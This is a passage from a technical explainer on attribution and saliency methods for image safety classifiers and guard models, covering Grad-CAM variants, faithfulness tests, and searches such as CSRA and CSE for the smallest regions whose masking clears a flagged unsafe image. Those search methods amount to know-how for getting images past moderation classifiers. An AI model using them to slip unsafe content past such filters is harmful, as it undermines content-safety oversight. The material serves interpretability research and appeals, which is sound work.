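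The right half of the heatmap is blank, even though the equipment there lowered the score. Without the equipment, the logit would be 3.5 and the score would be 0.97 instead of 0.75. The blank area could mislead someone appealing the flag. If they cropped out the right half and the left cells kept their values, the logit would be 2.7 and the score would rise to 0.94.

The map is also coarse. On an image 224 pixels square, each of the four cells covers a square of 112 pixels, so the value of 2.0 could come from a shoulder, a face or a hand. Software usually smooths the grid as it enlarges it, which makes four numbers look like a detailed heatmap. Real networks have finer grids. VGG-16, one of the networks tested in *Grad-CAM*, has 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels square, although every cell draws on a larger area of the image. That is enough to tell a person from a wall but probably not a strap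 from the skin around it. *Grad-CAM* also offers a sharper version, made by multiplying the map by one of the pixel-level maps. The added detail is weak evidence about which details mattered, because the pixel-level method barely distinguishes cats from dogs.

Averaging the gradients loses information too. Suppose the classifier used only the top row, where the gradients were 1 for skin and −0.6 for equipment, and the gradients in the bottom row were zero. The averages would still be 0.5 and −0.3, so the heatmap would not change. The bottom left cell would keep its value of 0.7 even though nothing in it could affect the score. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) attribute highlights on parts of an image that a network cannot use to the use of a single weight per channel. The next section describes their experiment.

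Grad-CAM is a poor substitute for masking. *Grad-CAM* describes its maps and masking maps as very similar in one example, but their average rank correlation across 2,510 photographs was only 0.25, where 1 would mean they ranked patches identically. The older gradient methods in the comparison did no better.

A small experiment in Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows another way to misread these maps. Birchfield trained a network to tell cats from cars after adding a white square to the top left corner of every car picture. The network learned to rely on the square, and its accuracy was 98 percent on test images with the square but 63 percent on images without it. On images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the input gradient. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favor because it exposes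 the shortcut even when the square is absent. That is a fair reading for a developer, but a moderator who saw an empty corner highlighted could easily conclude that it contained something suspicious, even though the map does give some information about what the network learned.

### Evidence against a flag

*Grad-CAM* removes negative values on the grounds that negative areas probably belong to other categories in the image. In its experiments, keeping these values made the maps worse at locating objects. The reasoning makes sense for a network with a thousand object categories. A cat that lowers the score for "dog" disappears from the dog map but appears in the cat map, so the user can still find it.

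A binary safety classifier has only one score, so it has no equivalent of the cat map. The medical equipment lowers that score, and cutting the negative values hides the equipment altogether. *Grad-CAM* offers a partial remedy: reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the calculation. In the example, this gives 0.4 for the top right cell, 1.2 for the bottom right and zero for the left half. Showing both maps side by side takes almost no extra work and would warn the appellant against cropping.

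Even a signed map can't compare "unsafe" with a specific alternative if the classifier's only other label is "safe". With an object classifier, a user can map the difference between the "dog" and "cat" logits to see why the label was "dog" rather than "cat". But "safe" covers beach holidays, surgery, marble statues and blank walls. If the classifier flags a photo of a medical patient as pornography, a map of the unsafe score can't show why it chose pornography over a medical image, because the classifier has no separate score for medical images.

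For a guard model, the right quantity to explain is z_yes − z_no, because the score depends on that difference. It is an easy mistake to compute the gradient of z_yes alone, since "yes" is the word the model produced. The resulting map would highlight a region that raises both values by 2, even though that region doesn't change the score. Such a region might only make both answers more likely relative to some unrelated word.

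Classifiers built on CLIP allow a more specific comparison, because CLIP can score an image against any caption. An investigator could map which parts of an image make it match "a nude person" better than "a patient in a hospital". For most of these classifiers, however, the map would explain how CLIP compares the two captions, not the flag, which comes from a small scoring model trained on top of CLIP. Q16 is closer to an exception because its verdict already depends on a competing text vector, though that vector's meaning, "morally positive", is nearly as broad as "safe".

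### CLIP and other vision transformers

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but most newer safety classifiers use vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between the tokens over many layers. CLIP's version adds a class token that summarizes the image, and the classifier computes f(x) from that token alone.

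The usual advice to use the last layer fails for CLIP, because CLIP discards the patch tokens after the final attention step. Their gradients after that step are exactly zero, so a map based on them is blank. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to CLIP using values from the final feed-forward layer. In a standard CLIP transformer, only the class token has a nonzero gradient there, so the map depends on how the software handles that token.

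Zhao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM one layer earlier, but it still did badly. On ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.27 for insertion, measured by CLIP's accuracy, and 0.34 for deletion, which removes the top-ranked pixels first and should give a low score. Its brightest point was on the object in only 18 percent of images.

Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, looks inside the last attention layer, where the class token collects information from the patches. The importance of patch i is

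H_i = max(0, Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic).

Here v_ic is channel c of patch i's value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the image-caption score with respect to the same channel of the class token's attention output. The factor λ_i measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues use it in place of the actual attention weights (covered in a later section) because those are close to zero for most patches. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.38 for insertion and 0.25 for deletion, and the brightest point in its heatmap was on the object in 89 percent of images. It took 0.017 seconds per image.

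This method should be easy to adapt to a safety classifier when the scoring model is linear. An investigator can replace the caption's vector with the weights w from w · f(x) + b, since the two play the same role in their respective scores. It is uncertain whether the results would be as good for nudity or violence, because these tests used object names as captions.

Zhao and colleagues also changed CLIP slightly to make their maps, running its attention layers as a single head instead of the usual several heads working in parallel. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted some of the surroundings. Zhao and colleagues prefer the single-head maps because these isolate the object named in the caption. But the surroundings may be what matters to someone looking for a shortcut feature, and the flag came from the unmodified model.

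Transformers in general require more choices. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard model and one image, depending on the layer, the values taken from it, and how the gradients are averaged. For their photograph of a terrier, some maps centered on the dog, others highlighted the background, and some looked almost inverted. Of the 175 papers they read that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers, only 26 justified their version or cited a paper that did. Someone who tries several versions and keeps the most convincing map is selecting for plausibility. Wall and colleagues ask authors to report each of these choices, and a vendor who shows heatmaps to moderators could reasonably be held to the same standard.

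The other gradient methods also have problems. According to *DAVE* (2026), gradient maps on vision transformers contain patterns that come from the architecture, so users get either unstable pixel-level maps or coarse patch-level ones. *DAVE* breaks the gradient into parts and suppresses the unstable ones, which produces stable, high-resolution maps. *LibraGrad* (2024) argues that Integrated Gradients doesn't work on layer normalization, a step that rescales each token to a standard size. For example, when a token fades in from zero, normalization undoes the fading, so nearly all the change happens at the very start of the path. FullGrad's exact sum also needs extra correction terms, because transformers typically use smooth functions instead of ReLUs.

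Guard models add a language model on top of the image encoder. Gradients of z_yes − z_no can still flow back to the image tokens, but mixing between patches complicates these maps, just as it complicates blocking tokens. A bright cell over a knife may reflect information that the knife's token picked up from the stain next to it.

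## Testing whether a highlighted region reflects the decision

One classifier and one photograph can produce dozens of different heatmaps, many of them convincing, so choosing between them requires a test that doesn't depend on how they look. The usual approach treats a heatmap as a prediction that changing a highlighted region will change the classifier's score a lot and changing a dark region will barely change it.

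*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines this using two conditions. Agreement means that the values predict the effect of every change in a chosen set, within a chosen tolerance. Validity means that the model was trained on inputs changed in this way. The definition was written for language models but works equally well for images.

Under this definition, a map can be faithful for some changes to an image but not for others. In the kitchen photograph, the occlusion values for the stain and the knife add up to 0.30, close to the true drop of 0.34 from masking both. For the two pistols, the values add up to 0.10, but the true drop is 0.90. The pistol map therefore gives the effect of masking either pistol alone accurately but greatly underestimates the effect of masking both.

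*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One measure checks only completeness, which is whether the attribution values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Integrated Gradients passes this check automatically. The tests below are harder to pass, but each can mislead.

### Deletion and insertion

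Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests, deletion and insertion, alongside RISE. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels first. If x_k is the image after k of n steps, the result is the area under the curve of scores:

Deletion = (1/n) · Σ_k ½ · [s(x_{k−1}) + s(x_k)], for k = 1 to n.

A low result is good, because it means that the score fell early. Insertion applies the same formula while adding pixels back in the same order, so a high result is good. For the kitchen photograph, treating the stain and the knife as the only regions gives:

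| Region ranked first | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain | 0.82, 0.56, 0.48 | 0.605 | 0.48, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.715 |
| Knife | 0.82, 0.78, 0.48 | 0.715 | 0.48, 0.56, 0.82 | 0.605 |

The map centered on the stain does better on both tests, even though a reviewer would probably prefer the other one. But the tests use only the order of the regions. A map that gave the stain 100 and the knife 99 would score the same as one that gave them 0.26 and 0.04, so a good score doesn't show whether the sizes of the values are accurate.

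The test also needs a control, since hiding any large part of an image may change the output. *AnswerMap* (2026) includes one. Its method prompts a VLM with one strip of the image at a time to check whether the strip contains what the question is about, then combines the replies into a map of 64 cells. On questions about text in photographs, graying out the top eight cells changed 53 percent of the answers the model had got right, while graying out eight random cells changed 8 percent. On more general questions the figures were 22 and 4.5 percent, so most correct answers stayed the same even when the region ranked most important was hidden. Redundant evidence elsewhere in the image or good guessing could explain this.

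A method's score also depends on which output the test tracks. Gu and colleagues took photographs that a classifier had mislabelled and searched for the regions that supported the correct label. Every method scored lower for the correct label than for the wrong one, because the classifier responded only weakly to the correct label. Someone investigating why a safety classifier missed a violation has the same problem, since the unsafe score is already low.

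The largest difficulty is the choice of filler. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the filler. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, w · x + b. Blacking out pixel i changes the output by w_i · x_i, so maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value, such as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, score best. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends on w_i but not on x_i, so the plain gradient scores best. Both maps are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes.

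Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fillers, perhaps because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from the network's usual inputs. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly bring the image closer to those inputs. This uncertainty applies to the insertion scores of RISE, PhaseWin and Grad-ECLIP. *Learn to Rank*, a 2026 comparison of attribution methods on vision transformers, averages its results over black, mean-color and blurred fillers. That makes it harder for a method to score well through a lucky choice of filler, but it also hides any disagreement between fillers, so separate results would be more useful.

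### When the mask itself changes the score

Behind the trouble with fillers is a more general objection to masking, which applies to the explanation methods as well as to the tests:

1. A masking experiment credits a region with the change in score that follows when filler replaces it.
2. Training shapes how a classifier responds to images like those in its training set, and gives no assurance about other images.
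3. Photographs with gray squares or black holes in them are rare in most training sets.
4. The filler may therefore change the score through its own color, edges or outline, whatever it covers.
5. So a change in score doesn't, by itself, show that the score depended on the hidden content.

There is good evidence for the fourth step. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and ran the altered photographs through ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Its predictions shifted toward "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, the labels were largely unrelated to the picture. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that hiding random squares reduced accuracy faster than hiding the most important regions first, because scattered squares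 look more like a maze.

A deletion test can fail to distinguish a network's own maps from random ones. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 and hid the top-ranked regions. This changed the network's predictions about as often as hiding the top regions from a different network's maps or from random maps. The LIME maps also varied with the color used to fill hidden regions. Across eight filler colors, the top regions agreed barely more than they would by chance.

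A safety classifier has no "crossword" label, so any such effect would appear as a shift toward safe or unsafe, and the direction is hard to predict. People often censor nudity with black bars or blurred patches, so a classifier that saw censored pornography in training might treat the mask as evidence of pornography. Hiding an exposed body could then leave the score high, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the body didn't matter.

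The objection matters much less to someone who is appealing a removal and plans to cover part of the picture and upload it again, because the covered picture is the input they care about, however unusual it is. It matters most to a developer who wants to know what the original score depended on.

Four replies try to make the removal more natural, and none works in every case.

Blurring avoids the sharp edges of a solid patch. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred image, since an oval region on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. Picard and colleagues found the same trade-off across common fillers, with those that removed more information also producing stranger images. They propose a filler tailored to each network, an image optimized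 until the input to the network's last layer is zero.

**Inpainting** uses a generative model to fill the removed region with plausible content. Picard and colleagues show how this can mislead when a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainting model asked to replace the snow will paint more snow, so the score hardly changes and the background looks irrelevant. Inpainting is reliable only if the classifier ignores the surroundings, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

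A vision transformer can process an image with some patches, or tokens, left out. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches this way, a small transformer usually kept its original label or chose a related one, and its own LIME maps clearly beat random maps. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends transformers for debugging for this reason. The method should suit classifiers built on the transformer version of CLIP, but it requires access to the model, and the patches must be dropped before the encoder mixes them.

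**Training with masks.** Training the classifier on masked images makes them less unusual as inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes the same remedy for text models. Training with masks also satisfies the validity condition in the definition above. But retraining creates a new model, so although a developer can train the next version this way, its maps won't necessarily explain a flag from the current one.

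An easier precaution is to repeat the experiment with another filler and with random regions of the same size. In *AnswerMap*, blur and gray gave nearly the same result (54 and 53 percent), while filling random regions had little effect. If the filler had caused most of the changes, filling random regions should have had about as much effect.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR computes a map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average color. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the map found pixels that carried useful information.

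ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of pixels were replaced, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike the training data, not from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data in which they knew that only four of each example's 16 numbers were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless numbers first. Removing numbers in that order without retraining made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good, but when they retrained, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

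On three image datasets, maps from input gradients, a variant called guided backpropagation, and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking and usually did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better than random.

But ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which isn't always what the original network used. Suppose a violence classifier relies on red smears, and a map correctly highlights them in every image. After the smears are removed, a retrained network can learn to recognize the weapons instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall and ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and they test several removal levels to catch this.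 That helps only if the map also ranks the weapons highly, which a faithful map need not do because this classifier doesn't rely on them.

ROAR also favors solid regions over scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of erasing pixels without using any information about the model. On photographs of birds, erasing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71 percent accuracy, while erasing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 percent. Erasing a solid block removes whole parts of the bird, whereas erasing scattered pixels leaves enough of the image to reconstruct it.

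They then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a variant of the test called ROAD. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. A good ROAR score is still evidence that the highlighted pixels are informative about the label, but it isn't enough to explain why the classifier flagged a particular image.

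### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't alter the image. It computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. If the first map reflected what the network had learned, the second should look different.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of the image network Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. A related test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned no general link between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

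Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Randomizing the weights hardly changed the output of guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, or of the sharper version of Grad-CAM, which takes its detail from guided backpropagation. Both produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model. Applied to a nudity classifier, they would probably draw a crisp outline of a body even if the classifier had learned nothing.

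The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the sign of each pixel's attribution. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so shapes from the photograph appear in the map. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. A moderator who sees only absolute values could therefore easily mistake a map from a randomized network for one from the trained network.

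If a method fails this test, that is a good reason not to use it for debugging. A pass shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and the map may still highlight the wrong place. Grad-CAM, for example, passes but can highlight pixels that have no effect on the output.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

Researchers can avoid many of these ambiguities by building a network for which they already know part of the correct answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built one that cannot use the bottom of the image, so any highlight there is an error.

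One test uses a modified version of VGG16, a network whose convolutional layers feed a grid of values into fully connected layers. Removing the last pooling step leaves a 14 by 14 grid, and all weights leading out of its bottom nine rows are permanently set to zero. Cells in the remaining five rows draw on overlapping areas of the photograph, so the output can still depend on pixels well below the middle. Tracing the connections back shows that the lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of the image, cannot affect the output.

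After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5 percent of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5 percent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. In one set they spliced together two ImageNet photographs, with the join exactly at the edge of the unseen strip. For the other they used the image generator DALL·E 3, which gave more natural scenes. They measured the error in a heatmap Λ as

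μ(Λ) = ‖Λ_bottom‖ / ‖Λ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared values and Λ_bottom is the part of the map over the unseen strip. The correct value is 0. They tested Grad-CAM and seven relatives, most of which differ in how they weight the channels:

| Method | μ, spliced photographs | μ, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.238 | 0.228 |
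| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Each score is the square root of the share of the map's squared values that fall in the strip, not a share of the heat itself. A uniform map would score 0.49, the square root of 0.24, and a map that scores 0.227 has about 5 percent of its squared values in the strip. Grad-CAM's error is therefore moderate on average, but it varied a lot between images, with a spread of 0.134 around the mean for the spliced photographs. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map.

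This happens because Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is zero in the disconnected rows. But its map is wrong here in a different way. It is blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, although only the bottom 24 percent is hidden from the network.

There is also a theorem, for a much simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The weights from the lower half of the grid are zero, and all others are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If the network has V filters and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell is at least

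[(V − 20) / √V] · √(h′w′ / 16π) · [τ² / (hw)] · ‖m‖,

where h × w is the size of the grid before pooling, h′ × w′ is its size afterwards, and m is the patch of the image under the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including the half that the network ignores.

The theorem covers only untrained networks, so by itself it is weak evidence about a trained classifier. It holds because, with random weights, the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive. The experiment is stronger evidence, although the size of the error may be specific to the network design used. In a network that averages each channel over the whole grid before a linear output layer, the gradient is the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information.

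### What an attribution cannot settle

The unseen strip exposes a flaw in particular methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a whole class of methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

Suppose a user wants to know how the score responds when one feature moves a little from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that brightening a region raises the score or that it lowers it, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of choosing the first when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

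specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule for reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. The conditions are:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
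- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behavior near the image with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the only feature is b, the brightness of a region, which is 0 in the black baseline and 0.5 in the actual image. Two classifiers both score 0.2 at the baseline and 0.8 at the image, so the attribution is 0.6 for both. At b = 0.5, one classifier's score is still rising with b, while the other's peaked at b = 0.4 and is now falling. The attribution doesn't show whether brightening the region slightly would raise or lower the score, because it measures the total change from the baseline to the image.

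This worst-case result shows that a Shapley map alone can't justify the conclusion without further assumptions about the model. It doesn't show that every Shapley map is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on three small image datasets, checking whether each method could predict the effect of changing a single pixel by up to 10 percent of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, as did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels are a hard test, and maps of whole regions might do better.

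The theorem leaves several things possible. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient gives the right answer. And a user can always query the model directly. Suppose the score can't change faster than L times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm and finds the effect with probability of at least

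1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000. For questions about a few regions, though, the direct approach is practical. To find out whether covering the knife would clear the kitchen photograph, someone can cover the knife and read the score, without an attribution map.

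### Overlap with a region drawn by a person

Many papers judge heatmaps by comparing them with boxes or outlines drawn by people. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two regions divided by the area they jointly cover:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A simpler measure, the pointing game, counts a hit if the brightest point of the map falls inside the box a person drew.

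In the kitchen photograph, a person asked to mark the weapon draws a box around the knife. A heatmap that fills this box exactly gets an IoU of 1, while the faithful heatmap, centered on the stain, gets 0. Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network recognizes a car partly by the road, so a heatmap that correctly highlights the road scores lower.

Overlap therefore measures whether a map is plausible, meaning that it matches what people expect, and whether it locates the object accurately. Accurate location is useful in itself for a system that blurs forbidden content. But Grad-ECLIP's high hit rate is evidence that it finds objects, and only indirect evidence that it explains CLIP's scores.

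Recent benchmarks increasingly measure whether a map reflects the model's decision separately from whether it falls on the object. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tests attribution maps for models that outline objects. It includes a deletion test, which shows differences that aren't visible in the maps, and a measure of how much credit falls outside the object. The second measure needs care because credit outside the object is correct when the model really uses the surroundings.

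Overlap with a reference region can test faithfulness only when that region is chosen from knowledge of the model rather than a person's judgment of the image. The unseen strip is one such region, and a shortcut that researchers plant in the training data can provide another.

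## The smallest region whose removal clears the image

Checking whether removing a region clears the image takes one call to the classifier. Finding the smallest such region is harder because there are many regions and combinations of regions to try.

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, point out that an attribution map ranks regions but doesn't show how many one must remove to change the prediction. They instead search for a counterfactual region, meaning one whose removal changes the prediction. They prefer a small region because blacking out the whole image usually changes the prediction too.

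### Necessary, sufficient and minimal

Suppose software cuts an image into segments, and R is a set of them. With a threshold t:

- R is necessary for the flag if hiding R clears the image, so s(x∖R) < t. A necessary region and a counterfactual region are the same thing.
- R is sufficient if the classifier still flags the image when everything except R is hidden.
- R is irreducible, or minimal, if no smaller part of R has the same property.

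Two images with a threshold of 0.5 show how these differ. The first is the photograph of two pistols, which scores 0.95 with both visible, 0.90 with one and 0.05 with neither. The second shows a syringe next to a bag of powder. It scores 0.80 as it stands, 0.30 with either object hidden and 0.05 with both hidden. (These numbers are illustrative, and assume that the background adds nothing.)

| Image | Irreducible sufficient regions | Irreducible counterfactual regions |
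|---|---|---|
| Two pistols | Either pistol | Both pistols together |
| Syringe and powder | Both objects together | Either object |

The owner of the first image has to cover both pistols, while the owner of the second can cover either the syringe or the powder. Both of those regions are irreducible, but if the syringe takes up 1 percent of the picture and the powder 6 percent, the syringe is the smallest region whose removal clears the image.

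*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) also defines a complete explanation, an irreducible region that is both sufficient and necessary. For both images here, that region is the two objects together, so it doesn't show the difference between the images that matters most to someone making an appeal.

Sufficient regions can be small. Kelly and Chockler found that about 4 percent of the image was enough, on average, for three networks to give the original label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found networks that made confident predictions with 95 percent of the image masked, using pixels that looked meaningless to people. A sufficient region does not necessarily explain the original verdict. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves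 Robustness* (2022) reports a search that found, for every random label it tried, a set of pixels sufficient to produce that label with confidence above 90 percent.

Counterfactual regions are somewhat more reliable because the altered image usually keeps most of the original. But a search that tries a thousand masks may find one that clears the image by accident, perhaps because of the mask's shape or color. A sensible control is to run the same search on randomly chosen segments and measure how often it succeeds.

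### Why the search needs shortcuts

An exact search over K segments can require up to 2^K trials. With 30 segments and SafeVision's speed of 0.07 seconds per label, running every trial would take more than two years.

A better exact method is unlikely to be fast in every case. Kelly and Chockler proved that the decision problems behind necessary, sufficient and complete explanations are co-NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly on every input.

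Image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that revealing more of an image can weaken the original verdict. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels that a network labels "ladybug", as it does the whole photograph, but revealing a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Similarly, revealing the medical equipment in the patient photograph lowers the nudity score. This makes the search harder. If classifiers were monotonic, we could confirm that a region was irreducible by putting back each segment in turn and checking that the image was no longer cleared. That check isn't enough for image classifiers, because a region that fails to clear an image may contain a smaller region that does.

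Vermeire and Martens's method, SEDC, starts by hiding each segment on its own. If no single segment changes the label, it takes the combination that has lowered the score most so far and tries adding each remaining segment to it, repeating this until the label changes. The result is always irreducible for a linear model but may not be for a nonlinear one, so they suggest testing all its subsets afterwards.

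### Trying every combination of a few segments

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, designed a search for images that a classifier has flagged as unsafe. Their algorithm, Counterfactual Super Region Attribution (CSRA), uses Grad-CAM to decide which segments are worth testing. It works as follows:

1. Cut the image into segments (30 in the main test) of similar color and position.
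2. Average the Grad-CAM values in each segment and keep the k segments with the highest averages.
3. Make a version of the image for every combination of those k segments, with the chosen segments in black.
4. Give each version a penalty and keep the version with the lowest one.

The penalty is

penalty = p + a + (1 if the classifier still flags the image),

where p is the remaining unsafe score and a is the share of the image that is black. With a threshold of 0.5, every version that is still flagged has a penalty of at least 1.5, and every cleared version has less than 1.5. A cleared version therefore always wins if there is one.

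Suppose each pistol is one segment covering 5 percent of the image. The penalty is 1.95 when neither or only one pistol is hidden and 0.15 when both are, so CSRA finds the pair that one-at-a-time occlusion misses.

However, CSRA doesn't always return the smallest region. A version that hides 10 percent of an image and leaves a score of 0.45 has a penalty of 0.55. One that hides 25 percent and leaves a score of 0.05 has a penalty of 0.30, so CSRA returns that one even though it hides much more. This compromise probably suits blurring, where a score just under the threshold gives little assurance, but not an appellant who wants to keep as much of the picture as possible.

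Bethany and colleagues set k to 8 in their main test, which gives 256 combinations, and to 12 for images collected from the web, which gives 4,096. Their later work used CSRA with ten segments, or 1,024 combinations. If a decisive segment isn't among the top k, none of the combinations includes it. A fallback step handles some of these cases by growing the mask 5 pixels at a time until the image clears or half of it is covered.

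Bethany and colleagues tested several methods on ResNet-50 classifiers for images of sexual content, self-harm and bullying (such as rude gestures, brandished weapons and racist symbols). The first experiment compared three general explanation methods, and the second compared CSRA with some of them on 151 flagged images per category. Each cell shows the share of verdicts that changed, followed by the share of the image that was masked.

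| Experiment and method | Sexual | Bullying | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Grad-CAM | 43%, 20% | 79%, 20% | 65%, 20% |
| First: Integrated Gradients | 32%, 20% | 29%, 20% | 41%, 20% |
| First: LIME | 100%, 65% | 100%, 64% | 100%, 72% |
| Second: Grad-CAM | 48%, 20% | 81%, 20% | 63%, 20% |
| Second: LIME | 100%, 66% | 100%, 61% | 100%, 77% |
| Second: CSRA, k = 8 | 70%, 22% | 95%, 13% | 87%, 11% |
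| Second: CSRA with growth step | 97%, 27% | 99.5%, 13% | 95%, 14% |

CSRA changed more verdicts than Grad-CAM in every category, and on bullying and self-harm images it did so with a smaller mask. But the comparison favored CSRA, which could test 256 masks and keep the best, while Grad-CAM was limited to one mask covering a fixed 20 percent of pixels. A fairer comparison would have enlarged the Grad-CAM mask until the classifier no longer flagged the image.

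The low figures for Integrated Gradients don't prove that it ranked the pixels badly, because its top pixels are scattered and a network can often still recognize an image with scattered gaps. LIME's perfect record is weak evidence without a control, since hiding a random two thirds of each image might have cleared many of them too.

### Adding segments until the verdict flips

In 2024, Bethany and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with Counterfactual Subobject Explanations (CSE), which needs far less computation. CSE ranks segments by their average value in a FullGrad map, then hides the top segment, the top two, the top three and so on until the classifier no longer flags the image. In their test, a search failed if hiding ten segments wasn't enough, so each image needed at most ten masked versions, compared with 1,024 for CSRA with k = 10.

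The shortcut can leave unnecessary segments in the mask. Suppose the map ranks the left pistol first, a patch of wall second and the right pistol third. CSE hides all three, although hiding the wall makes no difference. Vermeire and Martens's subset check would remove the wall from the mask. For a region of six segments, about the average that CSE needed, the check takes at most 62 more calls to the classifier.

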